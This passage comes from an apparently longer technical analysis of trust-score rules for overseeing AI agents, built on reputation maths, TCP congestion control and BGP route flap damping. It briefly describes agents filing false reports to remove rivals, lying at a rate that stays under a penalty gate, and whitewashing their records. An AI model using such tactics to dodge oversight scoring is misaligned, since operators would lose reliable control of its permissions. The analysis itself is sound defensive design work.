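They proved where this score settles. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability r. An average action multiplies g by λ and adds r, so g stops changing when it reaches r / (1 − λ). In the same way, b stops changing at w(1 − r) / (1 − λ). The factor 1 − λ cancels when we divide, and the score settles at

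r / (r + w(1 − r))

With a weight of 3, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at a score of 0.75, and one that succeeds 30% of the time settles at about 0.13. The forgetting factor affects how quickly the score reaches that level and how much it fluctuates afterwards, but not the level itself.

The formula divides the average good evidence by the average total evidence, and it guarantees nothing about a single run. In a simulation with λ = 0.985 and w = 3, scores averaged over 400 runs came within 0.007 of the formula's value.

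The simulation also tested how quickly the system removes a permission. Each agent had five scores for different kinds of reliability, combined so that the weakest counted most. At step 80, one agent began to give confident wrong answers on 70% of checks but otherwise stayed as cooperative as before. Its combined score fell below the gate of 0.55 after 3.1 steps on average. This is surprisingly fast, because by calculation three failures in a row would lower a single score only from 0.75 to about 0.64. In a typical run, the combined score must therefore have been close to the gate before anything went wrong, and bad luck could have pushed an honest agent's score below the gate too.

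The formula also gives the largest penalty weight that an honest agent can tolerate. For its average level to stay at or above a gate h, w can be at most

r(1 − h) / (h(1 − r))

An agent's weight is its odds of success divided by the gate's odds. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1, and a gate of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the largest weight is 11.

| Agent succeeds on | Gate at 0.5 | Gate at 0.7 | Gate at 0.9 |
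|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of actions | 9 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 95% of actions | 19 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| 99% of actions | 99 | 42 | 11 |

The weight and the gate therefore have to be set together. A weight of 5 is mild when the gate is 0.5, but when the gate is 0.9, only agents that succeed at least 97.8% of the time can stay above it on average.

### Penalties that grow with each failure

If failures carry a fixed weight, a dishonest agent can keep failing at some steady rate without losing trust. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) reports this problem in simulated markets where language-model agents could report rivals for breaking the rules. Some agents filed false reports to get competitors removed, so the researchers gave each reporter a reliability score. For a score that never discounts old reports, they derived the same formula for the long-run level. With a weight of 3 on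 false reports and a gate at two thirds, a reporter could lie in just under one in seven reports and stay above the gate forever.

An escalating rule closed this gap by making each false report count more than the one before. The first counts 3 times, the second 6 times, the third 9 times and so on, so the score of an agent that keeps lying at any steady rate falls towards zero. This rule did better than equal weighting in 10 of 12 test settings. Among starting weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7, a weight of 3 did best in six of nine settings and 1 never did, but the results varied too much to identify an exact best value.

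Honest agents also make mistakes at a steady rate. By calculation, an honest reporter that is wrong 1% of the time would fall below the gate after about 3,200 reports, and one that is wrong 5% of the time would do so after about 110. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too short for this to matter, and a low score only reduced the weight of a reporter's later reports. If the same rule controlled an agent's permission to work, it would eventually lock out every agent that sometimes makes mistakes.

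### One failure can cross the gate

A single failure can push an agent's score below the gate even when its average score is above it. Take an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, with a gate at 0.9, a forgetting factor of 0.95 and a weight of 3, well below the maximum of 11 given in the table. Its score settles at about 0.97. One failure from there lowers it to 0.84, and the agent then needs ten successes in a row to get back above 0.9.

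If the agent can keep earning points below the gate, it will spend roughly 9% of its time there. If it can't, its first failure locks it out, on average after 100 actions.

The short memory causes this. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, the record never holds more than 20 actions' worth of evidence, so one failure with a weight of 3 makes up a large part of it. An agent with a long perfect record can survive one failure only if w is no larger than

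λ(1 − h) / (h(1 − λ))

For a gate at 0.9, the largest failure weight that lets an agent with a long clean record stay above the gate after one failure is about 2.1 when the forgetting factor is 0.95 and 7.3 when it is 0.985. The operator has to keep the weight within both this limit and the one for the average. A longer memory makes that easier, but it also slows the response to an agent that has really gone bad. With a weight of 3, that agent would fall below the gate after one failure under the shorter memory and after three under the longer one.

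### Scoring the low end of the estimate

A penalty weight lowers an honest agent's score for as long as the agent works. An operator can instead be cautious about scores based on little evidence and become less cautious as the agent's record grows. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) takes a step toward this by reporting the amount of evidence next to each score, which distinguishes a newcomer from an agent with a long, mediocre record.

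Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, build the caution into the score itself. Their software decides which claim to keep when agents write contradictory facts to a shared memory. Each agent has a separate score for each subject, starting at 0.5 and drifting back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days. For high-stakes decisions, the software uses the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true success rate behind a record. If an agent has succeeded on a share p of n actions, and z is 1.96, the lower end is

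(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a perfect record, this score is n / (n + 3.84). Ten successes out of ten give 0.72, the same value that *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists for ten successful trials of a method for training robots. The next table compares this score with a weighted score without forgetting.

| Successes | Weighted score, w = 3 | Lower end of Wilson interval |
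|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 99 of 100 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 990 of 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The Wilson score is much stricter with new agents. A new agent with no failures passes a gate at 0.9 after 8 actions under the weighted rule, but needs 35 under the Wilson rule. For an agent with a true success rate of 99%, the Wilson score later becomes the higher of the two, because it keeps approaching 0.99 while the weighted score stays at 0.97 however long the record gets.

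The score also rises slowly and falls fast, although nobody chose a ratio. After ten straight successes, a failure lowers it about 5 times as much as another success would raise it, and after 100, about 48 times as much. The asymmetry comes entirely from the evidence, because the operator learns almost nothing new from one more success after a long clean run.

It has the same weakness as DynaTrust. After 1,000 straight successes, an agent would have to fail 90 times in a row before its Wilson score fell below 0.9. The 30-day half-life doesn't help much if the agent does all this in an afternoon. The operator could give old actions less weight as new ones arrive, but the record must still hold enough evidence for a good agent to pass. With only 20 actions' worth of evidence, even a perfect agent can't score above 0.84.

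Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, start from the failure rate the operator will accept and calculate how many clean runs an agent needs before it may act without approval. Ten clean runs can't rule out a true failure rate of 25.9% at 95% confidence. Ruling out 5% takes 59 clean runs in a row, and ruling out 2% takes 149. They never let a clean record, however long, unlock actions such as running unknown code from the internet or reading passwords.

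In their system, a single rejection resets the count to zero. To complete a run of 59 approvals, an agent that fails 1% of the time needs about 81 approval decisions on average, one that fails 5% of the time needs 392, and one that fails 10% of the time needs about 5,000. The rule separates these three agents well if approvals are slow, but an agent that submits thousands of actions a week will eventually get 59 in a row by luck, even if it fails 10% of the time.

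Taneja and Weber also warn that such records come from supervised work. If a reviewer stopped the agent's bad actions, a clean record may reflect the reviewer's care and is weak evidence of how the agent will behave without supervision. They know of no way to correct for this using the record alone.

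## Internet congestion control: what the AIMD results do and do not show

AIMD is the best studied of the three families of rule, because internet traffic has relied on it since the late 1980s. When a computer sends a file, the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) splits it into packets, and the receiver acknowledges them as they arrive. The sender limits how many unacknowledged packets it has in transit, and this limit is its congestion window. Classic TCP raises the window by one packet after each round trip without a loss. If a packet goes missing, TCP treats the loss as a sign that a link on the route is overloaded and halves the window. A window of 20 packets might grow to 21, 22 and 23, then fall to 11 after a loss. Most computers now run a successor called CUBIC, which raises the window along a curve, but the results below concern the classic rule.

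A congestion window resembles a trust score because it also determines how much the sender may do next. Some of TCP's convergence proofs apply to a single agent's trust score, but the best-known one requires several agents that share something.

### Two senders on one link

Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, looked for rules that would lead several senders to use a link fully and share it equally. Each sender has access to its own rate and a one-bit signal that indicates whether the link is overloaded, but not to the link's capacity, the number of other senders or their rates.

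Suppose a link can carry 100 packets per round. Sender A starts at 10 and sender B at 70. Each adds 1 per round until the total reaches 100, and then both halve their rates.

| Moment | A | B | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| Link full | 20 | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| After the cut | 10 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Link full | 35 | 65 | 30 | 100 |
| After the cut | 17.5 | 32.5 | 15 | 50 |
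| Link full | 42.5 | 57.5 | 15 | 100 |
| After the cut | 21.25 | 28.75 | 7.5 | 50 |

Equal additions leave the gap between the senders unchanged, and each cut halves it. After six cuts, or 135 rounds, the senders are less than one packet apart, but their total keeps swinging between 50 and 100. Chiu and Jain still counted this as convergence, because with a one-bit signal the load can only oscillate around its target.

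If the senders subtracted a fixed 10 packets instead of halving, they would go from 20 and 80 back to 10 and 70, climb to 20 and 80 again, and repeat. The link would be well used, but B would always send 60 more than A. Chiu and Jain proved that, among linear rules that rely only on the sender's own rate and the signal, the cut has to be proportional and the increase has to include a constant amount. This is a reason to prefer AIMD to fixed steps, provided that the agents share a limited resource and the operator wants them to have equal amounts.

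Smaller cuts keep the total steadier but close the gap between the senders more slowly. If the two senders cut their rates by 10% instead of 50%, the total would stay between 90 and 100, but the gap would take about 200 rounds to fall below one packet.

### When senders cut at different times

In Chiu and Jain's model, every sender gets the same signal at the same moment. Gorinsky and Vin (2002) wrote in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms* that this assumption was already well known to be unrealistic. On a real link, an overflowing queue may drop one sender's packets but not another's.

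Later work dropped the assumption. Wirth, Stuedli and colleagues (2018), in *Nonhomogeneous Place-Dependent Markov Chains, Unsynchronised AIMD, and Network Utility Maximization*, summarise what mathematicians have proved when each agent responds to an overload only with some probability q. The agents' shares keep moving, but they have a single long-run distribution, and the average shares approach the same values from any starting point. An agent that adds a per round and multiplies its rate by b when it cuts ends up with an average share proportional to

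a / (q(1 − b))

If two agents use the same steps, but A responds to every overload and B to only half of them, A gets one third of the capacity on average and B gets two thirds. The theorem requires one shared capacity, a fixed and positive probability q that each agent responds to an overload, and independent draws at each overload.

The probability of a cut may also depend on the agents' current shares. *On Unique Ergodicity Of Coupled AIMD Flows* (Ferraro, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which there is still a single long-run distribution. The probabilities must change smoothly as the shares change. On average, a cut must also bring any two possible states closer together by at least a fixed proportion, and two copies of the system must always have some minimum chance of making the same gap-closing cut. An operator could break the smoothness condition by giving agents much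 harder work as soon as they entered a higher tier. Their chance of a cut would jump at the boundary, and the theorem would no longer guarantee a single long-run distribution.

Proofs are also harder when agents share two resources at once, such as a reviewer's time and a computing budget. Ferraro and colleagues found an error in an earlier proof for this case. They repaired the proof by changing the algorithm so that the agents regularly stop and wait until both resources have been overloaded the same number of times.

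### One agent's score

A single agent's trust score has no link to share, but a simpler theorem covers it. Suppose the score T has no ceiling, each success adds a, each failure multiplies the score by b, and each action fails independently with probability p. After one action, the expected score is

(1 − p)(T + a) + pbT

In the long run the average stops changing. Setting this expression equal to T gives

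T = a(1 − p) / (p(1 − b))

For a = 1, b = 0.5 and p = 1%, the average is 198. The same formula produced the long-run AIMD scores given earlier.

*Rate of Convergence for the 'Square Root Formula'* (Ott, 2006) proves that such a score has exactly one long-run distribution and approaches it from any start. The proof compares two copies of the process that start at different scores and then have the same successes and failures. A success adds the same amount to both, which leaves their difference unchanged, and a failure multiplies the difference by b. With b = 1/2, copies that start at 1000 and 0 are within one point of each other after ten failures, which takes about 1,000 actions at a failure rate of 1%.

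So the score settles in a statistical sense, but it moves around a great deal. From Ott's formula for the variance, the standard deviation is

(a/p)√((1 − p) / (1 − b²))

which is about 115 in this example. An operator who looked at the score once would learn little about the agent. A reading of 100 is common for an agent that fails on 1% of its actions, and it is also quite possible for one that fails on 3%.

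A ceiling on the score mainly affects agents that rarely fail. With a maximum of 100, the agent that fails on 1% of its actions spends a little over half its time at the ceiling, and its average score is about 86 (computed). The ceiling hardly matters for an agent that fails on 10%, because its score rarely gets that high.

### When more trust brings more work

For the same 1% failure rate, TCP's average window is about 12 packets, far below 198, because the window grows more slowly with each success. A TCP sender with a window of W packets sends W packets per round trip but adds only one to its window, so each successful packet adds just 1/W. A larger window gives the sender more chances to lose a packet each round trip without growing any faster.

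A trust score behaves like this if the operator lets an agent perform as many actions a day as it has points, but adds only one point per day. Suppose the agent fails once in every 1/p actions and its score peaks at W. A failure then cuts the score to W/2, and the agent needs W/2 days to get back to W. It averages 3W/4 actions a day during that time, so one cycle contains

(W/2) × (3W/4) = 3W²/8

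actions. A cycle also contains 1/p actions, because it ends with a failure. Therefore W = √(8/(3p)), and the average score, 3W/4, is

√(3/2) / √p ≈ 1.22 / √p

At a failure rate of 1%, the score climbs from about 8 to 16 over eight days, then falls back to 8, for an average of about 12.

Mathis, Semke and colleagues (1997) used this argument to predict TCP's speed in *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm*. When losses are random rather than evenly spaced, the constant rises from 1.22 to 1.31, which gives an average of 13. In their simulations, the law fitted well at loss rates below about 1%. At higher rates, senders often lost several packets in one round trip and had to stop and wait, so they were slower than predicted. Short connections didn't fit either, because a sender may need several cycles to reach its long-run average. *Modeling TCP Throughput with Random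 Packet Drops* (2014) adds that the law fails when losses are very rare, because the predicted window grows without limit, while real windows have a maximum.

Ott and Swanson (2006), in *Asymptotic Behavior of a Generalized TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm*, model both cases together. When the failure probability p is small, the typical level is proportional to 1/p if each success adds a constant amount, and to 1/√p if each success adds an amount inversely proportional to the current level. The next table compares the two cases for a rule that halves the score after each failure.

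| Agent fails on | Average, one point per success | Average, one point per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of actions | 1,998 | 39 |
| 1% of actions | 198 | 12 |
| 4% of actions | 48 | 6 |

For an agent whose workload grows with its trust, the right law depends on whether the operator counts successes per action or per unit of time. Under Microsoft's calibration guide, an agent regains a fixed number of points for each day without a violation. This is closer to the square-root case, although a violation subtracts points instead of multiplying the score by a fraction.

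Calendar rules keep an agent's exposure low. An agent that is ten times as reliable gets only about three times the score, and so about three times the work. That protects the operator from an agent that looks reliable and then turns bad, but it also wastes much of what a very reliable agent could do.

If the operator adds a point per success and lets the workload grow with the score, trust compounds. An agent that starts at 50 performs 50 actions on its first day, gains 50 points, performs 100 actions the next day and has 800 points after four clean days. Its score rises by only one point per action but doubles every day. The average score also depends on whether it is taken over time or over actions. The agent works more slowly when its score is low, so low scores count for more in the average over time. That average, calculated from Ott's distribution, is about 144, compared with 198 over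 actions.

The square-root pattern also appears outside computer networks. In *Stochastic Chemical Reaction Networks with Discontinuous Limits and AIMD Processes*, Laurence and Robert (2024) found AIMD processes in models of chemical reactions, where a quantity grows steadily and is cut at a rate proportional to its size. They derived the quantity's long-run distribution explicitly.

### Sharing a reviewer's time

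Chiu and Jain's fairness result would apply to trust scores if the agents competed for one limited resource and all received the same signal when it ran out. Human review time could be such a resource. Suppose a reviewer can check 100 actions a day. Two agents each raise their submissions by one action per day until the queue is full, and then both halve them. The numbers in the two-sender table apply unchanged, and the agents end up with equal shares of the reviewer's time.

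There is evidence that AIMD can divide work outside networking. *AIMD scheduling and resource allocation in distributed computing systems* (Vlahakis, Athanasopoulos and McLoone, 2021) uses it to split a stream of jobs among computers. Each computer accepts jobs at an increasing rate until the common queue is empty, and then they all cut back. The paper proves that, if jobs arrive at a constant rate, the acceptance rates settle at stable shares whatever step sizes each computer uses.

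An operator may want to give careful agents more review time than careless ones, but if every agent cuts back whenever the reviewer is overloaded, they all get equal shares. Under the formula for unsynchronised cuts, an agent that backs off half as often gets twice the share, so the operator can favour careful agents by having them back off less often. Wirth and colleagues let each agent's probability of backing off depend on its average share so far and on a private cost function. They proved that the average shares then approach the division with the lowest total cost, even though the agents receive only the one-bit signal and never communicate.

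When each agent's trust score depends only on its own successes and failures, the agents have no shared limit and no common signal. One agent's score can rise without lowering another's, and nothing makes the scores converge. Using AIMD for such scores therefore doesn't make them fair.

Cutting a trust score also has a different effect from cutting a sending rate. When TCP senders halve their rates, they relieve the overload that caused the losses, so they can expect fewer losses for a while. Halving an agent's trust score leaves the agent as likely to fail on its next action as before, unless it now gets easier work. A network can use frequent losses as a normal part of finding the right speed, but an operator who let agents raise their permissions until something broke would be using real failures to find the limit.

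### Never zero, but still below the gate

An AIMD score can't reach zero through failures alone, because half of a positive number is still positive. Ten failures in a row take a score from 100 to about 0.1, and the next success takes it to 1.1. Even after very heavy loss, a TCP sender waits and then tries again with one packet, so it can discover that the overload has passed. An agent can't make such a test if an operator's gate blocks all its work, so it stays locked out even though its score is above zero.

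Halving can quickly take an agent below a gate. With a ceiling of 100 and a gate at 50, one failure from the ceiling leaves the agent at exactly 50. It then needs 50 successes in a row to get back to 100, and any failure before that puts it below the gate. An agent that fails on 1% of its actions has a 39% chance of failing before it gets back. Starting from the ceiling, it falls below the gate after about 350 actions on average. The shop's fixed-step rule, by contrast, let an agent with a 5% failure rate issue about 24,000 refunds before it fell below the same gate.

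An agent that can keep earning points below the gate takes only about 6% of its actions there, but one that can't loses its permission for good after those 350 actions. A gentler cut would help, since an agent that lost 10% of its score at each failure would need seven failures close together to fall from 100 to below 50.

The convergence theorems don't show when a score first crosses a gate. D'Auria and Palmowski (2026), in *Exit Problems for Additive-Increase and Multiplicative-Decrease Markov-Modulated Processes*, derived equations for this in a continuous-time model. In their model, the failure rate, the speed of recovery and the size of the cut can all change after each failure. That would let an operator model an agent that becomes less reliable after an error, for example because it is working from a corrupted file. The score rises continuously but falls in jumps, so it usually lands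 well below the gate when it drops past it. A halving can leave an agent anywhere between half the gate and the gate itself, so in the example above it may need up to 25 successes to return.

### Late reports

Chiu and Jain assumed that senders react to each signal before the next one goes out. They named delay as an open problem and expected performance to get worse as the feedback became older. In their two-sender example, if the overload signal takes ten rounds to arrive, the senders keep adding after the total reaches 100 and don't halve it until it reaches 120. The total then drops to 60, so it swings by 60 packets instead of 50, and the link is overloaded for a third of the time.

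That assumes the senders cut only once. The link stayed overloaded while the first signal was on its way, so ten more signals would follow it. If the senders halved in response to all eleven, the total would fall from 120 to less than 0.1, although one cut was enough. Modern versions of TCP avoid much of this by treating several losses within one round trip as a single signal, as Mathis and colleagues describe.

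Agents' failures often come to light late as well. Suppose a shop audits refunds a week after the agent issues them, and a software update makes the agent mishandle one type of refund. By the time the auditor finds the first mistake, the agent has made nine more. If each mistake halved the agent's score, one fault would take it from 100 to about 0.1, and the score would keep falling after the shop had fixed the fault. Under a rule like TCP's, the shop would cut the score once and ignore further failures on actions that the agent took before the cut.

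The drawback is that a dishonest agent could commit many frauds before the first report arrived and be penalized for only one. To reduce this risk, the shop could ignore late failures only when they have the same innocent cause, or limit how much money an agent can refund before an audit. Lasting swings can also have causes other than delay, as the section on repeated games shows for two agents that score each other.

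### Failures that an outsider causes

A TCP sender slows down after packet loss regardless of who caused it. Kuzmanovic and Knightly (2003), in *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks*, showed how an attacker can use this to keep an honest sender slow with little attack traffic. The attack depends more on TCP's response to heavy loss than on the halving. A sender that loses many packets at once shrinks its window to one packet and waits at least a second before trying again. If that packet is also lost, the sender doubles the wait.

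The attacker sends a short burst that overflows a queue on the route, so the honest sender loses packets and starts to wait. Just as the wait ends, the attacker sends another burst. Because most senders use the same minimum wait, a single burst can make many of them stop together and try again just as the next burst arrives.

In one test on the internet, the attacker sent bursts lasting a tenth of a second, 1.1 seconds apart. It averaged only 0.9 megabits per second but cut an honest sender's rate from 9.8 megabits per second to 1.2. In simulations of web traffic, the attack made pages take 3.5 times as long to arrive on average when the link was half loaded, and five times as long when it was nearly full.

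The timing of the bursts matters more than their volume. In a simple model where an interrupted sender waits exactly one second, bursts one second apart stop it completely. Bursts 0.75 seconds apart use more traffic but do less damage, because the sender resumes after one second and can send until the next burst at 1.5 seconds. It can therefore send for a third of the time.

Kuzmanovic and Knightly found no easy defence against the attack. A router program for detecting unusually heavy senders missed it because the attacker's average rate was low. Randomising the length of the wait weakened the attack only slightly, and removing the wait would make the network perform worse under real congestion. Researchers have since found that other ways of managing router queues weaken the attack.

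The same weakness exists in trust rules if a third party can cause or report an agent's failures. A rival could overload a service that the agent depends on, or complain about work that was correct. For example, a rule might add 1 to the score after each success, halve it after each failure and set the gate at 50. Suppose a rival gets a false failure recorded on 4% of the actions of an agent that never makes a mistake. If the false failures come at random and the agent can keep working below the gate, its score is above 50 about 40% of the time. If the rival spaces them evenly, one in every 25 actions, the score settles into a cycle between 24 and 48 and never reaches the gate again. If falling below the gate stops the agent's work, two false reports in quick succession lock it out, even from a perfect score.

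Rules that require an unbroken clean run are closest to TCP's fixed wait. Under Taneja and Weber's requirement of 59 approvals in a row, a rival that caused one false rejection in every 59 decisions would stop a perfect agent from ever qualifying. A calendar rule would be even easier to attack. If promotion required seven days without a violation, and each violation restarted the count, one false report a week would prevent the agent from ever being promoted.

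An operator who looks only for reporters that complain unusually often could miss this attack, as the routers did. The operator would do better to check whether reports tend to arrive when an agent is about to recover, and to verify them before they affect its score. If many agents fail at the same moment, the operator should look for a fault in a shared service before blaming the agents. Reliability scores for reporters, like those in Ye and Steinhardt's markets, would also help against false complaints, but not against a rival that causes real failures, because those reports would be true.

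The attack can also affect more than the sender it slows down. *Low Rate TCP Targeted DoS Attack Disrupts Internet Routing* (Zhang, 2007) showed in laboratory tests that such bursts can disrupt the sessions routers use to exchange information about which parts of the internet they can reach. These sessions run over TCP, so an attacker who causes only brief packet losses can make working routes appear unreliable.

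## Route flap damping: how noise locked out good internet routes

The internet is made up of more than 70,000 separately run networks. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which blocks of addresses they can reach and by what path. When a link fails, the network behind it withdraws its route, then announces it again once the link recovers. A route that keeps changing is said to flap. In the early 1990s, each flap made routers across the internet recalculate their paths. Some crashed under the load, which caused more flaps. In 1993 engineers developed route flap damping, in which a router temporarily ignores a route that has changed too often.

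Route flap damping works like an inverted trust score. The router keeps a penalty for each route, which starts at zero, rises with each failure and fades over time. Successes don't lower it, so the rule has no asymmetry ratio and a route recovers only as time passes.

### A penalty that halves every 15 minutes

Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan (1998), in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, wrote the rule up as a proposed internet standard, RFC 2439. They left the exact numbers to manufacturers and operators. Cisco, a large maker of routers, chose these defaults:

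- a withdrawal adds 1000 to the penalty, and a change of path adds 500
- the penalty halves every 15 minutes
- the router stops using the route when the penalty exceeds 2000
- it uses the route again when the penalty falls below 750

A penalty of 3,000 has to halve twice to reach 750, so it keeps the route out for 30 minutes. In general, a penalty X takes 15 × log₂(X / 750) minutes to decay to 750. Three withdrawals two minutes apart bring the penalty to about 2,740 and exclude the route for 28 minutes.

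The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. If a route fails every ten minutes, its calculated penalty settles into a cycle between about 1,700 and 2,700. With only the 2,000 threshold, the router would drop the route for six and a half minutes, use it for three and a half, and drop it again at the next failure. Neighbouring routers would receive each switch as another route change, so damping would itself cause flaps. With the lower threshold for restoring the route, the router drops it once and leaves it out until the failures stop. The shop could do the same by suspending its refund agent below 50 points and restoring it only at 60.

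Cisco also limits the exclusion to an hour after the last failure by capping the penalty at 12,000, which takes four half-lives to fall to 750. Even without the cap, a hundred failures in quick succession would keep a route out for under two hours, because doubling the penalty adds only 15 minutes.

### One failure, counted four times

Villamizar and colleagues wanted route flap damping to slow down unstable routes without delaying well-behaved ones. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that it could exclude a sound route for up to an hour after a single failure.

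The main example has five networks, all linked to each other. Network 1 leads to the destination, and an outside network, X, is connected only to network 5. When network 1 loses its link to the destination, it withdraws the route. Network 5 still has backup routes through its other neighbours because the withdrawal takes time to spread, but all of them also pass through network 1. So X receives one backup path from network 5, then a second, then a third, and finally a withdrawal.

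X therefore records three path changes at 500 points each and a withdrawal at 1000, which brings the penalty to just under 2500. If someone repairs the link a minute later, X still ignores the route for about 25 minutes (computed), and it has no other way to reach the destination. Operators at the time were advised not to suppress a route before its fourth flap, but that doesn't help here because one failure has produced four flaps.

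Mao and colleagues simulated a single failure that ended after 500 seconds, then measured how long distant networks took to regain the route. Recovery took more than 33 minutes on average in a fully linked group of ten networks, and about an hour in the largest groups. Without damping, it took less than 30 seconds. On a layout copied from part of the real internet, damping excluded the route in 11 of 50 runs. This raised the average recovery time across all 50 runs from 1.7 seconds to 243 seconds, or about 18 minutes on average for the 11 affected runs.

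The researchers also searched public routing records for sequences in which paths grew longer and then disappeared. They found 6,828 sequences long enough to set off damping on one day in November 2001 and 8,533 on one day in January 2002. Each could have led to a false exclusion, but the counts don't show how many did. Bush, Griffin and Mao (2002), in *Route flap damping*, tested this directly by withdrawing a block of addresses at known times. One planned withdrawal in August 2002 reached an observation point as seven messages within five minutes. Under Cisco's values, those messages bring the penalty to 3,694, enough to exclude a repaired route for over half an hour.

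Damping hurt well-connected networks most, because they have more backup paths and so produce more messages per failure. Four messages caused by the same failure were no stronger evidence against a route than one, whereas four independent failures within a few minutes would have been strong evidence.

The same thing can happen to the shop's refund agent. Suppose one wrong refund leads to an audit finding, a customer complaint and a dispute from the bank. If the shop records these as three failures, the agent loses 27 points instead of 9 and falls from 70 to 43, below the gate. The shop can prevent this by grouping reports under the refund's reference number. Routers can't do the same because routing messages have no such number, and a router usually can't identify what caused a message.

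Mao and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this. After a real failure, a network works through its backup routes from best to worst, so they suggested that the sender label each new route as better or worse than the last. The receiving router would add a penalty only when the direction changed, such as from worse to better. In simulations this removed the false exclusions, but the router let through up to eight more messages before suppressing a route that really was unstable. The method also needs every sender to report its preferences, and neither operators nor manufacturers showed any interest in building it.

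Another option is to keep a separate penalty for each path, so that the backup paths don't add to one total. Villamizar and colleagues had suggested this as the default, but the routers that Mao and colleagues describe keep a single penalty for all the changes a neighbour reports for one block of addresses. Separate penalties make evasion easier. *BGPeek-a-Boo* (2021), a method for tracing the source of attack traffic, announces the same addresses repeatedly with a new path each time, and relies on damping to treat each path as a new route with a clean record. A dishonest agent could use separate records per path in the same way to whitewash its history.

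In 2006 the routing group of RIPE, a forum for network operators in Europe, advised operators to stop using damping. Smith and Panigl (2006), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route-flap Damping*, reported a case in which one withdrawal had turned into 41 events a few networks away. Routers had also become much faster since the 1990s, so flaps did less harm, and Smith and Panigl judged that damping now did more harm than the flaps themselves.

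### Raising the threshold

Five years later, Pelsser, Maennel and colleagues looked for settings that would catch only the worst routes (*Route Flap Damping Made Usable*). They connected a Cisco router to a large internet provider and a busy exchange point for a week in 2010. Its modified software calculated every penalty but never excluded a route, so the researchers could compare many thresholds on the same traffic.

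3% of address blocks caused 36% of the messages. The next table gives the estimated effect of each threshold. The last column is calculated from Cisco's half-life and its restore threshold of 750.

| Threshold | Address blocks suppressed during the week | Cut in update traffic | Shortest exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 13.2% | 47% | 21 minutes |
| 4000 | 3.4% | 26% | 36 minutes |
| 6000 | 1.3% | 19% | 45 minutes |
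| 12,000 | 0.2% | 11% | 60 minutes |

Raising the threshold from 2000 to 6000 spares nine in ten of the blocks that the default would suppress and keeps about two fifths of the saving in traffic. On this evidence, Bush, Pelsser and colleagues (2013) reversed the 2006 advice in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping*, telling operators that damping was usable with a threshold of at least 6000. They gave the share suppressed at the old default as 14%, a figure that in the original paper is the share of all penalty readings at or above 2000. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014) made similar recommendations in an internet standard, RFC 7196, *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, with a threshold of 12,000 for cautious operators.

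A higher threshold works well here because good and bad routes behave differently. Most of the blocks that passed 2000 spent at most an hour above it in the whole week, which suggests a single event and the updates it triggered. The worst blocks flapped for days. Of the 64 that had high penalties for six hours or more, 53 also passed 18,000, so almost any threshold would have caught them. No threshold will separate an operator's good and bad agents this cleanly if they fail at rates of 1% and 3%.

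The table also shows that a higher upper threshold excludes fewer routes but keeps each of them out for longer, because the restore threshold stays at 750. Cisco capped penalties at 12,000, so no route could have exceeded an upper threshold set at that figure. An operator who followed the cautious advice without new software would have switched damping off without noticing. RFC 7196 therefore told manufacturers to allow penalties of at least 50,000.

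It also suggested a test mode, in which a router calculates penalties without acting on them, much as the researchers' router did. Operators of AI agents could likewise score agents for a few weeks without acting on the scores, to see how many good agents a proposed rule would have suspended.

### Old defaults still in use

RFC 7196 told manufacturers not to change their default thresholds, because a change could disrupt networks that relied on them. As a result, operators got the safer values only if they looked them up.

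In *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) made the first measurement of how many networks used damping. From seven places around the world, they announced and withdrew test addresses in rapid bursts and then paused. If a network on the path used damping, the announcements stopped arriving partway through the burst, and the route came back only some time after the burst ended, usually within an hour. They then used a statistical model to work out which network on each path was responsible.

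At least 9% of the measured networks used damping, and the true share may be higher because the test could not detect networks that damp only their own customers. Replies from almost 50 operators indicated that about 60% of those using damping had kept the manufacturers' defaults. If so, roughly one measured network in twenty was still running the settings that Mao and colleagues had criticised 18 years earlier. APNIC's *A look at Route Flap Damping in the wild* (2020) explains that operators don't expect a manufacturer to ship harmful settings. Cisco's routers leave damping off by default, but an operator who turns it on gets the default threshold of 2000.

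*Revisiting Recommended BGP Route Flap Damping Configurations* (Mosig, Bush and colleagues, 2021) repeated the 2010 study with data from June 2020, when the volume of routing messages had grown about tenfold. The researchers replayed the messages that 25 networks had received and calculated the penalties. With a threshold of 2000, at least one of the 25 would have suppressed 29% of address blocks in the older IPv4 system and 37% in the newer IPv6. Mosig's November 2021 summary of the work, *Should You Update Your Route Flap Damping Parameters?*, still recommended a threshold of 6000 to 12,000, and Cisco's default was still 2000.

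Mosig also argued that the advice should last because penalties decay exponentially, so only exponential growth in updates could make the thresholds unusable. That doesn't follow, because the penalty for a route that fails often levels off at a value roughly proportional to its failure rate, so twice as many failures produce about twice the penalty. The recommended thresholds still worked after a decade of growth, which is better evidence that the advice should last.

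Nobody seems to have repeated the count since the 2020 study. Randy Bush, one of the researchers, was still citing that study on a mailing list for network operators in March 2026.

### Failures spaced to escape the rule

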